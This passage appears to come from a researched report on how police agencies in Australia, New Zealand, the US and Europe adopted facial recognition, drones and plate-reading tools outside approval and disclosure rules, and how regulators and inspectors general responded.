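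Australia's privacy code requires government agencies to complete a privacy impact assessment for every project with a high privacy risk, so the AFP had to assess Clearview before using it. AFP policy gave staff the privacy officer's contact details, but none of the ten completed even the preliminary screening. At least three had received no privacy training in the previous year. The AFP had no logs of access to Clearview and, for many uploads, no record of which picture an officer had sent.

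The AFP told the regulator that its officers had weighed the risks in other ways, and had judged them manageable in a limited trial and less important than removing children from harm quickly. Angelene Falk, the information and privacy commissioner, rejected this defence. In December 2021 she ruled that the AFP had breached the code and a wider duty to maintain systems for complying with it (OAIC, 2021). Falk, who could give orders, unlike her Canadian counterpart, directed the force to hire an independent assessor, make any changes the assessor recommended, and put the relevant staff through updated training. The AFP had by then begun to review its rules on free trials and had created a post for evaluating software, but Falk was not satisfied that these steps would prevent a repeat.

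### New Zealand: approval at the wrong level

New Zealand Police approved their trial, but not at a high enough level. The force contacted Clearview in January 2020 and used a trial licence in February and March. Most of the searches were tests on about 150 pictures of police volunteers. About 30 other searches were for roughly five suspects, according to a summary by the privacy association IAPP. Police decided the software was of little use in New Zealand and stopped using it.

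An internal governance group had approved the trial. But *Use of emergent technologies* (2020), by the police oversight authority (IPCA), records that nobody had obtained approval from the Police Executive (the force's senior leadership) or consulted the privacy commissioner or the government's chief data steward. The force's own review judged the trial against 2018 principles for the safe use of data. RNZ (2020), the public broadcaster, reported that the trial also lacked a necessary sign-off from the Cabinet.

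The police had not told the regulator about the trial. It became public in May 2020, when RNZ's *Police trialled facial recognition tech without clearance* (2020) described documents obtained under the Official Information Act. According to the NZ Herald, police spokespeople had told RNZ twice that month that the trial was still running, and later said this was wrong. Andrew Coster, who had become police commissioner in April, had not heard of the trial and ordered a stocktake of similar technology.

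The review that followed found that police were generally conservative in using new technology and broadly complied with privacy principles, but it recommended tighter control. By that September the force had a policy on trials. It also set up a central group, which reported to a member of the Police Executive, to oversee new technology. The oversight authority agreed with these steps and ordered nothing further.

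### How agencies control unapproved tools now

By March 2026, 11 of the 13 US agencies had introduced some way of tracking outside face-matching systems, according to GAO. The agencies chose quite different controls. They had carried out 17 of GAO's 26 recommendations. GAO had closed four others as no longer valid and still listed five as open.

| Agency | What staff must do | Introduced |
|---|---|---|
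| Postal Inspection Service | Log the system, date, employee and case number | October 2021 |
| Secret Service | Record each use of a partner's system in case-reporting software | January 2022 |
| Customs and Border Protection | Notify the privacy office of actual or proposed tools that use personal information | June 2022 |
| FBI | Coordinate purchases with the Science and Technology Branch | August 2022 |
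| Marshals Service | Use only tools approved by its lawyers and investigations division | October 2022 |
| Bureau of Diplomatic Security | Submit tools to the chief technology officer for review | August 2025 |

Managers can use a log to see which tools staff have already used, but an approval rule lets someone refuse a tool first. The border agency's directive also requires the privacy office's involvement before staff use a tool. The FBI's rule, as GAO describes it, covers procurement, so it may miss the free trials that caused the problem.

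The four closed recommendations concerned risk assessments at agencies that said they had stopped using outside systems. The tax investigators reported no use since their approval rule took effect in December 2022, and the Capitol Police said their log showed none. This fits the prediction that staff use a questionable tool less once someone is watching. However, when a log depends on employees to fill it in, an empty log could also mean that they used the tool without reporting it.

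Similar problems recurred at the Australian Federal Police (AFP) even though it was under a regulator's order. Between January and August 2023, AFP computers made 742 connections to PimEyes and 35 to FaceCheck.ID, two face search websites. A journalist's freedom of information request exposed the connections. The force told senators that 27 users were involved, eight of them for training, according to Cyber Daily. iTnews' *Australian Federal Police officers using more online face search tools* reports that up to ten uses may have been for operations, which internal guidelines did not allow. The force was able to count these connections, which it had been unable to do with its Clearview searches.

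The same year, more than 100 AFP staff were using Auror, a platform on which shops share crime reports and camera footage, without a privacy or cybersecurity review. After the news site Crikey revealed this, the force suspended use of the platform. In May a senior officer had told parliament that Auror needed no privacy assessment because its images were comparable to those from surveillance cameras (Panichi, 2023, *Auror crime-reporting software didn't need privacy assessment, Australian police chief says*). By December the AFP had done one anyway. It then resumed using the platform and did so 365 times in 2024, according to Information Age (2025). The AFP's *Privacy Impact Assessment Register* also lists a September 2024 assessment of the force's own face-matching system, so the force does now review tools that go through official channels.

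### Poor management or evasion?

The regulators mostly blamed bad management. The evidence supports them on the original trials, since officials who were hiding these tools would probably have made different mistakes. The RCMP's privacy unit asked the people it expected to know. After the first press reports, a coordinator in the Australian unit emailed colleagues to ask who had approved the software and reminded them not to use any software without clearance. New Zealand's spokespeople said that a finished trial was still running, which made their force look worse than it was.

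This explanation is weaker for the period after managers found out. From February 2020, the RCMP knew it had given the privacy commissioner a false answer and had promised an assessment before using such software. It kept using Clearview for five more months and never began a full assessment. But it told the commissioner it would continue, so it was openly refusing his advice rather than concealing its use.

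The AFP's later conduct is harder to excuse. Emails released by the Australian Federal Police (2023) show an operations manager from the child protection unit discussing a facial recognition study in May 2022, with a Clearview address copied in. Talking to a supplier breaks no privacy rule, even five months after an adverse ruling. But the force also denied that any third party was using Clearview on its behalf, and later confirmed that a foreign police agency had run Australian case material through the software, according to Crikey. In internal emails, police discussed the risk of media attention and planned how to present the searches favourably. Those emails are evidence that officials knew about the searches and cared about publicity, but they do not prove that anyone lied to the regulator. The foreign agency may have chosen the software without being asked.

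Bad management can also suit an agency, because it doesn't have to write assessments for tools it doesn't know its staff use. Tracking those tools was not especially hard, either. When GAO asked the 13 US agencies about tracking outside systems, seven called it feasible or raised no specific concern, and the other six did not comment. The Drug Enforcement Administration and the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives have known since 2021 that they lack such tracking, and the Justice Department told them to introduce it in an interim policy in December 2023. As of March 2026, neither had done so. Both said they were waiting because the department had put its final policy on hold.

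## New York's police and the inspector general who audits their surveillance disclosures

The rules that officers overlooked in the Clearview cases mostly dealt with privacy or new projects in general. New York City has a law specifically about police surveillance tools, the Public Oversight of Surveillance Technology (POST) Act, which Mayor Bill de Blasio signed in July 2020. The Act requires the New York City Police Department (NYPD) to publish an impact and use policy for its surveillance technology, and an inspector general to audit the department every year. The NYPD published dozens of policies, but many covered broad categories of equipment, so readers often couldn't tell which devices officers were using or what the devices could do.

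### What the Act requires

The Act applies to equipment, software and systems that can collect, keep, process or share audio, video, location, thermal, biometric or similar information. It exempts routine office equipment, parking-ticket devices, internal communications technology and cameras that protect city infrastructure. The New York City Department of Investigation's *DOI's Office of the Inspector General for the NYPD (OIG-NYPD) Issues Report* (2024) lists ten subjects that each policy had to cover under the original law:

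1. what the technology can do
2. the rules and restrictions on its use
3. the safeguards against unauthorized access to its data
4. how the police keep, access and use the data
5. how members of the public can obtain the data
6. what kinds of outside organizations can have the data, and on what conditions
7. what training users need
8. how the department checks that staff follow the policy
9. any tests or reports on health and safety
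10. any potentially disparate impact of the policy on groups protected by the city's human rights law

The NYPD must post a draft policy at least 90 days before it uses a new technology. The public then has 45 days to comment, and the police commissioner must consider the comments and publish a final policy within another 45 days. For technology already in use when the law took effect, drafts were due by January 11, 2021.

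When New York's police enhance an existing surveillance technology or use it in a new way, they only have to add an addendum to its existing policy, without public comment. This gives them a reason to classify a new device as an enhancement. For a new technology, they must publish a policy and take public comment, but unlike police in Seattle or Oakland, they don't need anyone's approval. The policies also don't show how often officers use each tool, whereas New Orleans requires its police to report facial recognition use to the city council.

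The inspector general's office is part of the city's Department of Investigation, so it is within the city government but outside the police. Each year it must assess whether the police followed their policies, describe known or suspected violations, and recommend any changes. Under the city charter, it can investigate, audit and recommend, but it cannot stop the police from using a tool.

### Thirty-six policies, more than 80 technologies

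The New York City Department of Investigation's *An Assessment of NYPD's Response to the POST Act* (2022), the inspector general's first audit, concluded that the NYPD had "largely complied" with the wording of the law in issuing its policies. But the office could not do the compliance audit that the same law required. Many policies used identical general language about keeping and sharing data, and did not clearly state how long the police kept it or which agencies could see it. An auditor can't check whether officers kept a recording too long if the policy doesn't state a limit.

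Some of the vagueness came from the law itself, because the council had asked about the disparate impact of each *policy*, not of the technology. A department could comply by explaining that its rules forbid discrimination, without discussing whether the software makes more errors on some faces than on others. Only five of the 36 policies also addressed the technology.

The larger dispute was about grouping, the practice of covering several technologies with one policy. In *Oversight of NYPD's Implementation of the Public Oversight of Surveillance Technology*, her testimony to the council as head of the Department of Investigation, Strauber (2025) counted more than 80 technologies under the three dozen policies. The NYPD told the inspector general that it grouped technologies partly because of time constraints and operational considerations. It also argued that many of its tools worked in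 the same way and that the Act did not require it to inventory each one.

The inspector thought the most logical reading of the Act required one policy for each technology. Otherwise the police could place a new device in an existing category and start using it at once, without notifying the public or the council. Grouping technologies under one policy also made auditing harder. The NYPD had shown the inspector a list of its technologies, but the list did not include what each one could do, so the office could not check whether a policy covered every capability.

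The audit made 15 recommendations, including separate policies, named recipients of data and quarterly updates on new tools, and the department rejected 14 of them.

### Is a robot dog a camera?

The Digidog is a four-legged Boston Dynamics robot that weighs about 70 pounds and can climb stairs while an officer steers it from a tablet. The NYPD leased one for a trial that de Blasio ended in April 2021 after a public backlash. The department had named the robot in its policy on "situational awareness cameras" and described it there as a device that could transmit video and sound and let officers talk to people nearby.

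In April 2023 Mayor Eric Adams and the police commissioner, Keechant Sewell, announced that the Digidog would return. They also introduced K5, an autonomous security robot, and StarChase, a system for attaching GPS trackers to moving cars. That year the NYPD also adopted two phone apps, one for comparing fingerprints and one that showed police data about whatever place the phone pointed at. The department issued no new policy for any of the five technologies. On the day of the announcement it published addenda covering all but the Digidog, which it said needed none because the 2021 policy already mentioned it.

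A police spokesperson told City & State (2023), a New York politics magazine, that the announced devices were "enhancements" of existing cameras and GPS tools, to which the 90-day rule did not apply. The Legal Aid Society (2023), which represents people who can't afford a lawyer, complained to the inspector general that June. It argued that the devices were new and that the public should have had a chance to comment.

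The inspector mostly sided with the police on this point. In May 2024 she found that four of the five devices were enhancements or new uses, so addenda were enough. But she also found that the police had left out required information. The StarChase addendum, for example, did not adequately explain the special rules for using the device or what data outsiders could receive.

The New York City Department of Investigation compared the policy with purchase records and found that the NYPD had bought two Digidog robots of a more advanced model, each with a thermal camera and an arm that could open doors and lift 11 kilograms. The NYPD had also bought a laser scanner for making three-dimensional maps and a sensor for hazardous gases. The policy disclosed none of these features.

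The disclosure also contained the standard sentence that there were "no known health and safety issues". The robot manufacturer's manuals warned of broken bones, amputated fingers and death, and advised against using it in homes. The NYPD acknowledged using one in a residential setting in July 2023.

At a council hearing in December 2023, the NYPD argued that a single surveillance technology can include many types of equipment and that the Act does not require a policy for each. The inspector general accepted part of this argument, agreeing that new hardware needs no new policy if an existing one already describes everything it can do, and that similar devices can share a policy that names them. The inspector general also acknowledged that the Act does not clearly separate an enhancement from a new technology.

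But the department's reading of the Act does not explain why its disclosures left out some capabilities. Even if the Digidog is a kind of camera, the Act requires an addendum for enhancements, and the robot's new ability to open a door and map a room is an enhancement. The evidence therefore shows that the department failed to give required notice, and that there is also a real disagreement about how much notice the law required.

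The case does not show that the NYPD tried to hide its Digidog robot, which it presented at a press conference. The department also left out facts that would have reassured people. Its internal guide banned officers from arming the Digidog or using it for surveillance, but the published policy did not mention the ban on weapons. The police said they had deployed the robots only five times by the time of the audit, including once with the fire department after a parking garage collapsed.

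The Brennan Center, a legal advocacy institute, takes a harsher view, arguing that police use the Act's flexible provisions to avoid their obligations altogether. That overstates the evidence, because the department followed the full procedure in one case where it accepted that a technology was new. In 2024, before a planned trial of gun-detection scanners in the subway, it published a new draft policy and opened the 45-day comment period (City & State, 2024).

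The NYPD accepted five of the inspector general's seven recommendations, including a separate policy for the Digidog. The department refused to add ways of tracking how officers used each technology or to discuss the disparate impact of the technologies themselves, neither of which the Act then required.

### Drones that other units were flying

The next audit found that the NYPD's drone policy was inaccurate as well as vague. The policy required a specialist technical unit to operate and supervise every flight. *DOI's Office of the Inspector General for the New York City Police* (New York City Department of Investigation, 2024) found that transit, highway, emergency and counterterrorism officers, among others, had been running their own drone programs without that unit. The policy also omitted several capabilities, including fully autonomous flight, mapping and an attachment for breaking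 windows.

The inspector then tried to check whether the flights had followed the policy, but the NYPD supplied records only for the Transit Bureau. This does not prove the department refused access, since so many units were flying drones that the records may have been scattered. Either way, the inspector could not determine whether the flights complied, and the public had a policy that misdescribed the program.

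In March 2025, the NYPD accepted all ten recommendations from this audit (NYPD, 2025). Most were to correct or complete a document, and none was to stop flying drones.

### Facial recognition through another door

The NYPD's rules on facial recognition are stricter than those of many agencies that tried Clearview. A detective sends a photo to the Facial Identification Section, which compares it with arrest and parole photos. Under the policy in force in 2025, searching any other collection required a specific reason and the approval of one of three senior officials. New uses of the technology also required an addendum to the published policy.

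In August 2025, defence lawyers at the Legal Aid Society sent the inspector general a complaint, *Violations of NYPD's Facial Recognition Policies*, that described two ways around these rules. One was to use another unit inside the department. A detective investigating a public lewdness case had asked the Facial Identification Section for a match, and it found none. A few hours later she recorded a possible match, which, according to case records, came from the Special Activities Unit in the Intelligence Division. Police then arrested Trevis Williams, a Black man who, according to Legal Aid, did not fit the victim's description and had nothing to do with the crime.

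The other way was to use another agency's software. In June 2024 a fire marshal ran a face search on a photo of a suspect and emailed the results to an NYPD detective. He also offered to get the man's driving-licence photo. The judge in the resulting criminal case said the fire department had done "what the NYPD could not", because police rules did not permit so wide a search.

The evidence is stronger for the fire marshal's search because a court decision quotes the emails, but they do not show whether senior police officials had approved the search. Legal Aid said it did not know which photos the intelligence unit searched, what software it used or whether it had permission. Legal Aid had reason to believe that the unit sometimes used photos from a regional drug-enforcement program. If the unit searched only the usual arrest photos with different settings, it may not have broken the rule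 on outside collections.

The department maintains that it has never arrested anyone solely because of a facial recognition result. In Williams's case, police also conducted an identification procedure, though Legal Aid called it unduly suggestive. This defence concerns the evidence for the arrest and doesn't address whether the unit was allowed to run the search.

Legal Aid asked the inspector to investigate and publish the results in the next annual audit. The New York City Department of Investigation's *DOI's Office of the Inspector General for the New York City Police* (2026), an annual report released that April, contains no finding on the complaint. It reports five investigations that had been open for six months to a year at the end of 2025. An investigation prompted by the August complaint would have been open for only about four months by then, so the count does not show whether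 the inspector began one.

Jeanene Barrett, the inspector general Legal Aid had written to, left in December 2025, and an acting inspector supervised the annual report. Hoodline (2026), a local news site, estimated that the inspector general's office would have about one investigator for every 2,400 police officers even if it filled its vacancies.

### The council changes the law

By February 2025 the inspector general had stopped trying to audit everything. Strauber told the council that month that checking compliance with every policy each year "is not feasible", and that her staff concentrated on the technologies of greatest public concern. She supported three bills that matched 11 of the 15 recommendations from 2022. The NYPD still rejected nine of those 11.

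In May 2025 the council amended the Act through Local Law 56. The police must now publish a policy for every new and distinct surveillance technology and describe the disparate impact of the technology itself. They must also record each time they give surveillance data to an outside organization, and audit their use of facial recognition. On February 4, 2026, the department revised all its policies to comply. It moved the Digidog from the camera policy to one on tactical robots, almost five years after the first robot's trial ended.

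The inspector's annual report shows how the recommendations on the POST Act then stood:

| Outcome | November 2022 audit | May 2024 audit | December 2024 audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendations | 15 | 7 | 10 |
| NYPD's first answer | Rejected 14 | Accepted 5, rejected 2 | Accepted all 10 |
| Implemented | 6 | 5 | 7 |
| Partially implemented | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Accepted but not yet implemented | 2 | 0 | 0 |
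| Under consideration | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Still rejected | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| No longer applicable | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Across all subjects since 2015, the NYPD had implemented 159 of the inspector's 275 recommendations and rejected 47. But eight recommendations from the 2022 audit were still listed as rejected until the council imposed the inspector's remedy through the new law. The department then rewrote its policies.

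Three of the four remaining rejections concern information that would help the inspector compare the policies with what the police actually do. The NYPD will not hand over the data access and retention terms in its existing contracts with surveillance companies, or provide quarterly updates with the same terms from new contracts. It also still refuses to add the usage tracking that the inspector requested in 2024.

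The contract terms matter because the inspector otherwise depends on the police to report new tools. The department now sends updates twice a year, and the ones the inspector described in April 2026 listed no newly acquired technology. That may well be correct, but regularly receiving new contracts would have let the inspector check, at least for tools the department pays for.

The new facial recognition policy is more informative than the old one in some respects. The NYPD's *Facial Recognition* (2026) names the two suppliers, Dataworks+ and Idemia. The draft stated that the software does not use AI or machine learning, but the department removed that claim after members of the public pointed out that these terms have no standard definitions. Searches outside the arrest and parole photos now appear to need approval from all three senior officials, because the policy joins their titles with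 "and" where the earlier version used "or".

However, neither of Legal Aid's main concerns is clearly resolved. The policy does not mention the Special Activities Unit. It covers other agencies' requests for NYPD face searches, but not NYPD detectives' requests to other agencies. A detective could still argue that a fire marshal's search is not a police search.

### Los Angeles: an inspector with a commission behind him

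Los Angeles's inspector general also makes recommendations, but he reports to the Los Angeles Police Commission, a civilian body. In July 2026 he sent it the *Review of the Department's ALPR System and Use in the Field*, which covers automated licence-plate readers (ALPR).

The department had access to 298 plate-reading cameras on poles, 140 on the roofs of police cars, seven on trailers and about 1,500 inside police cars. Most of this network required no new cameras because in 2023 the department switched on plate reading in the video systems its cars already carried. In August and September 2025, the network read more than 210 million plates. Alerts from the in-car cameras led police to recover 337 stolen vehicles and make 74 arrests. In another 161 cases, the plate matched the list but the vehicle was not stolen.

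The commissioners knew about the plate readers, having approved the department's policy on using them in February 2023 and later accepted donations to buy 49 of the pole cameras. In June 2025 the department gave them a technology report that emphasized the readers' value in investigations. The inspector was concerned about the companies that held the data.

Officers use an application from Flock Safety to search license plates recorded by in-car cameras from another supplier, Axon. The department had no written agreement on how Flock would protect that data, and the inspector could not determine how much of it Flock could see. Flock had also lent the department 50 cameras after the Palisades fire of January 2025. The chief of police signed a six-month agreement for them, but the city attorney's signature line was blank. The cameras were still on loan in July 2026.

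These gaps worried the inspector because University of Washington researchers had reported that a Flock pilot program let federal agencies see local plate data without the local agencies' knowledge. California bars its police from sharing such data with federal agencies. At the inspector's request, the department checked searches in Los Angeles and found none containing "ICE" or "immigration". The check offers limited reassurance because officers enter case details as free text and may not have used either term. The department's own audit division had issued only one report on the plate readers, in 2022.

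The department failed to keep proper agreements, even though the California State Auditor had recommended in 2020 that it add data safeguards to its contracts with plate-reader companies. Nothing in the review suggests that the department hid the cameras from the commission.

The inspector recommended suspending new cameras and contracts until the public had been consulted and the department had reassessed its suppliers. If the department kept using plate readers, the inspector wanted every supplier agreement to require the commission's approval, even when no money changes hands. This requirement would cover loans and free trials like Clearview's.

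New York's police decide whether to accept such a recommendation unless the council passes a law, while the commission in Los Angeles can make it department policy. The commission already had that authority in 2020, when the State Auditor asked for safeguards, but six years later the department still could not produce all the agreements.

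## New Orleans: live facial recognition run by a private partner

The Los Angeles inspector wanted the police commission to approve every supplier agreement, even a free one. New Orleans police had no such agreement with Project NOLA, a nonprofit that sent them facial recognition alerts without a contract or payment from the city. Bryan Lagarde, a former officer, founded it in 2009. In May 2025, The Washington Post's *Police secretly monitored New Orleans with facial recognition cameras* revealed that police had reported none of the alerts, although a city law required them to tell the council how often they used facial recognition.

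### What the 2022 ordinance allowed

The department had relied on a narrow idea of ownership before. In November 2020 it told the ACLU, a civil liberties group, that it did not "employ" facial recognition software, though its detectives had been getting face searches through the state police and the FBI. A police spokesman then said that "employ" might have meant owning the tool, according to Input's *New Orleans police lied for years about facial recognition technology*. Shaun Ferguson, the superintendent at the time, said he hadn't known that his department had access to facial recognition.

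The council responded by banning the technology. The Lens' *New Orleans City Council bans facial recognition* quotes the ordinance, which forbade city officials to possess, "access" or use the software or any information derived from it. Officials could still use evidence from outsiders, as long as the city had not produced it, asked for it or known that it was being produced.

On July 21, 2022, as killings rose, the council voted 4–2 to partly lift the ban and let police request face searches when investigating certain violent crimes. Insurance Journal (2022) put the number of listed crimes at 39. Police had no software of their own, so they had to send a still image to a state "fusion center", an office in Baton Rouge where agencies pool data. Examiners there compared the image with a database and returned a match only if at least two of them agreed. The ordinance did not allow police to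 use facial recognition as a general "surveillance tool" for tracking people in public.

The department's own policy required a supervisor to approve each request and the detective to exhaust other ways of identifying the suspect first. Three council members wanted a judge or magistrate to approve searches too. They dropped the idea just before a second vote on August 4 because the criminal court's judges said nobody had shown them how the technology worked, according to The Lens' *Council passes ‘guardrails’ ordinance on police use of facial recognition* (2022).

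The August ordinance instead relied on reporting. Every quarter, police had to tell the chair of the council's criminal justice committee how many searches they had requested, the suspects' demographics, and whether the searches had led to matches or arrests. Governing's *New Orleans City Council Regulates Facial Recognition* adds that the department had to review the technology's effectiveness after a year.

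### How an alert reached an officer

For more than a decade, Lagarde had supplied police with ordinary video from cameras on bars, homes and other private buildings. After a local woman left Project NOLA $87,000, he bought cameras that could recognize a face from about 700 feet away. According to The Washington Post, they went live in early 2023, though Lagarde later said it was 2022. About 200 of the network's 5,000 cameras can now match faces, mostly in the French Quarter and the nearby business districts.

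Lagarde built a database of faces partly from police mug shots. In 2023 Project NOLA said the database held more than 30,000 "local suspected and known criminals". A match with a shorter "hot list" triggers an alarm. That list contained about 250 people in December 2025, according to Michigan Public's *Live cameras are tracking faces in New Orleans. Who should control them?* (2025). Some are wanted by police agencies, and Lagarde tracks others on his own initiative because he believes they are involved in serious crime.

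When a camera matched a passer-by to the list, an app sent the person's name and location to officers' phones. The officers quickly looked up the person, went to the place and tried to make an arrest. They could not search the system themselves or change the list. Officers therefore received alerts without submitting a photo, filling in a request form or asking a supervisor for approval. The department compiled its figures for the council from requests to the state center, so those figures did not include the alerts.

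The two examiners also did not review the alerts, and their review matters more when cameras scan a crowd. Suppose the software wrongly matches two people once in every 100,000 comparisons, and 10,000 people pass a camera in a day. Checking each of them against 250 names takes 2.5 million comparisons and produces about 25 false alerts. These numbers are illustrative because Project NOLA has not published an error rate.

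Police also asked Project NOLA for help. In 2024 a detective investigating a snatched phone sent Lagarde still images from city cameras. Lagarde searched by clothing to find better footage of the suspect, then used facial recognition to get a possible name. The detective compared the suspect with photos on social media and obtained an arrest warrant. Lagarde put the man on the watchlist, and a few days later the cameras detected him and alerted police, who arrested him. The police report said that Lagarde had helped to identify the suspect but mentioned neither facial recognition nor the alert.

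### What the reporters established

The reporters began requesting public records about the alerts in February 2025. They compared police reports, court records and internal emails with Project NOLA's Facebook posts, and interviewed Lagarde. They concluded that the cameras had played a role in dozens of arrests over about two years. In at least four cases, the person faced only nonviolent charges. In most of the arrests on which police supplied detailed records, officers had not disclosed the face match. None of the cases appeared in the department's reports to the council.

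The often-quoted figure of at least 34 arrests is weaker evidence, because it comes from Project NOLA's own posts. The city does not track such arrests, and Lagarde said he posts only a small fraction of his successful matches, so the real number may be higher. It may also be lower, since David Barnes, a police sergeant who oversees legal research, said Lagarde sometimes exaggerates his technology's role. The finding that police did not report the cases doesn't depend on the exact number.

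Superintendent Anne Kirkpatrick said she paused the alerts in early April 2025 after a captain identified them as a possible problem. On April 8 she emailed Project NOLA that the alerts must stay off until she was sure they were lawful. The pause came more than a month before the article appeared but after the reporters had started asking for records, so the captain's review may not have been the only cause. The pause at first covered only the district that includes the French Quarter, according to ASIS International's *Facial Recognition Technology in the Crosshairs*, and became citywide a few weeks later.

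Lagarde says he was open about facial recognition from the start. He also told Fox News that Kirkpatrick had assured him that live alerts complied with the department's policy. If that is true, the head of the department knew about the alerts and thought them lawful. Kirkpatrick's spokesman told the reporters that the department "does not own, rely on, manage, or condone" officers' use of AI connected with the cameras. Yet the department confirmed that some officers had installed the network's app on phones and police workstations.

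### Why three overseers missed it

The reports the council received from police gave it little reason for suspicion, because they suggested that police hardly used the technology. Over one nine-month period, police reported making 15 requests to the state center. Thirteen went ahead, and five of those produced a match. Two of the matches were wrong, and none of the requests led to an arrest, according to Verite News' *NOPD use of facial recognition leads to zero arrests in nine months* (2023).

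But the council knew that Project NOLA existed. The Lens illustrated its report on the August 2022 vote with a photo of the group's control room, and the caption described the group as a partner of the police. At the same meeting, the council passed another ordinance asking for data on police requests for video from two government surveillance hubs. If the ordinance had also covered Project NOLA, the data would have shown how often detectives asked Lagarde for video, though it would not have revealed the automatic alerts.

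The city's independent police monitor became involved after the exposé, when the council asked for help. Within about a month, her staff had spoken with officers and police leaders and met Lagarde, according to the Office of the Independent Police Monitor's *June 2025 OIPM Monthly Report* (2025). They learned about the alerts readily, which suggests that access was not the main obstacle. Nobody had asked earlier, and press accounts of the 2022 ordinance describe no role for the monitor in checking the police's figures.

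The court-appointed monitor came closer to finding the alerts. It oversees a 2012 consent decree, a court-enforced agreement between the city and the US government to reform the police. The monitor raised facial recognition in its annual report for 2022. The New Orleans Police Department objected in its *NOPD Response to OCDM 2022 annual report* that auditing its facial recognition policy was "outside of the Consent Decree" and that no new audits were needed. But the Office of the Consent Decree Monitor's *Monitor's 3rd Quarter of 2023 Report* (2023) lists a review of compliance with the policy among the office's planned work.

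A federally mandated audit examined 19 requests from 2023 and found that only one had produced a match that helped investigators. Several investigators told the auditors that they were reluctant to ask again because the state center was slow and rarely found anyone. As ASIS International notes, the audit did not mention Project NOLA. The auditors started from the request forms, so they could check whether detectives had followed the official procedure, but not whether they were also using a faster one. The investigators' complaints were a clue that detectives might be looking elsewhere.

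Outsiders had better leads because Project NOLA publicized some of its matches. Matthew Wollenweber, a local security engineer, asked the police for records about those matches. He wrote in a June 2025 opinion piece for The Lens, *NOPD is using images of you from more than 5,000 cameras*, that he was repeatedly told there were none. That may have been true, because a private server can send an alert to an officer's phone without leaving a record in police files.

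### Does the law cover a tool the city doesn't own?

Some city officials argue that the police were only receiving tips. Jason Williams, the district attorney, compared Lagarde to a neighbor who sees a crime from her window and reports it. Eugene Green, the councilman who sponsored the July 2022 ordinance, had said that even under the earlier ban investigators could use information "if it was dropped into their lap". ASIS International describes the 2022 rules as letting police use face matches that someone volunteers, and also request such evidence from a third party when investigating a specific crime.

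The comparison works for a single unexpected phone call. It is much weaker for officers who installed an app to receive matches, and it fails for the detective who sent Lagarde pictures of a suspect. If the 2022 amendments kept the earlier exception for outside evidence, it does not cover the alerts, because officers knew the system was producing them. The ACLU's *New Orleans Police Continuing to Use Live Face Recognition Despite City Law* (Stanley, 2026) reports that Project NOLA also had police permission to put cameras on city property.

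Ownership is also a poor test of what the ordinance covers. The ordinance makes police report searches done at the state center, and the city doesn't own that software either. The ACLU of Louisiana says the law allowed some facial recognition but not live recognition by a third party. Agaro (2025), in *Project Dystopia*, written for the Electronic Privacy Information Center, calls the use a "clear violation". Kirkpatrick has said only that the cooperation might have violated the ordinance.

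The better reading is that police had to tell the council about at least the searches they had requested, and probably the alerts too. On that reading, they failed to report, but the evidence does not prove that they planned to deceive the council. Project NOLA boasted about its matches on Facebook, and Lagarde sometimes appeared beside officials at news conferences. Officers may have believed that a private group's alerts were exempt. Leaving the matches out of police reports is more troubling, because defendants then couldn't challenge them. Danny Engelberg, the chief public defender, pointed out that Project NOLA, as a private body, has no duty to share information about matches either.

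### The pause and the proposed law

Kirkpatrick announced a formal review of how many officers had used the alerts, how many arrests had followed, how often the matches were wrong and whether police had broken the ordinance. Stanley's article, published a year after the pause, mentions no results from the review.

She also asked for broader powers so the city could run its own live system, arguing that it could not protect privacy through a private business. Lagarde considers his network more accountable because the people who host the cameras can unplug them. But unplugging a camera does not let a host find out who is on the watchlist or correct a false match.

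Green and another councilman, Oliver Thomas, proposed an ordinance that would have allowed live facial recognition for missing persons and 49 listed crimes, including purse snatching. Police could have run the system themselves or hired a contractor such as Project NOLA. A police legal official wrote the ordinance, according to Biometric Update's *New Orleans to vote on nation’s first real-time facial recognition policing program*. The ordinance would have kept quarterly reporting and required information on the software's accuracy. In the ACLU of Louisiana's *Big Brother in the Big Easy*, opponents objected that real-time alerts leave no time for the careful human review that the 2022 safeguards required.

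Immigration became the larger obstacle. The proposal barred the use of its data for immigration enforcement, but a state law that took effect on August 1, 2025 made it a crime for local officials to refuse certain federal immigration requests. French (2025) reported in *New Orleans May Hand Its Police Live Facial Recognition Tech* that Councilman JP Morrell said he would vote no for this reason. Thomas withdrew the proposal in August after several postponements, according to Axios' *New Orleans delays decision on facial recognition expansion* (2025). The 2022 rules stayed in force. The council had no contract with Project NOLA to cancel or payment to withhold.

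A draft revision of the New Orleans Police Department's *Facial Recognition and Characteristic Tracking for Criminal Investigations* (2022) would close part of the reporting gap. Officers would have to log every time they request or use facial recognition through "any outside entity", along with the name of the supervisor who approved it. But the draft would also let police use the technology to locate people, which the 2022 procedure did not provide for.

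### Use after the pause

The pause stopped the app's alerts to city police, but in May 2025 Project NOLA's staff were still passing on suspects' locations by phone, text and email. In December Lagarde said he still sent the department "unsolicited" tips, since he knew who it was looking for. State police and federal agencies kept receiving his matches.

Project NOLA says police requests for its video dropped by nearly 80% after May 2025, when supervisors allegedly warned officers that they could face discipline, according to Biometric Update's *New Orleans crime camera network limits police over video release policy*. The drop fits the prediction that scrutiny alone reduces use, but Project NOLA is in a dispute with the police, and its figure includes requests for ordinary footage.

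Emails that Wollenweber obtained show that officers were still sending Lagarde photos in November 2025 so that he could locate suspects. On November 5, Lagarde told a detective that he had "reactivated your account" and expected to restore the department's service soon. Wollenweber says his records requests showed that the department never ordered officers to stop using the network. Supervisors may still have warned officers informally, but without an order, Kirkpatrick's pause depended largely on Project NOLA keeping the alerts off.

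Biometric Update's *Project NOLA reopens network to New Orleans police, LFR alerts still suspended* reported that Project NOLA had reopened its network to city police by December, without live alerts. Wollenweber received no police records from after November, so the emails cannot show whether officers kept requesting face searches into 2026. He had also filed a complaint against the officers who sent the photos, but the department dismissed it, saying that asking Project NOLA for a search was not a "use" of facial recognition.

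## Europol: a parallel data system and machine-learning models the supervisor had not reviewed

The New Orleans council had no contract to cancel when it learned about Project NOLA's alerts. Europol's regulator has much stronger powers and can order the agency to erase data or stop processing it, but it also learned late. Europol did not tell the regulator until April 2019 that almost all of the agency's operational data was in a system without basic security controls.

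Europol is the European Union's police agency, based in The Hague, with more than 1,000 staff. It cannot conduct its own investigations. National police forces send it data from their investigations, such as phone records and the contents of seized devices, and its analysts search that data for leads and links between cases.

Two overseers check how Europol handles personal data. The data protection officer, Daniel Drewer, works inside the agency. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), now headed by Wojciech Wiewiórowski, is an independent regulator for EU bodies and took over supervision of Europol in May 2017.

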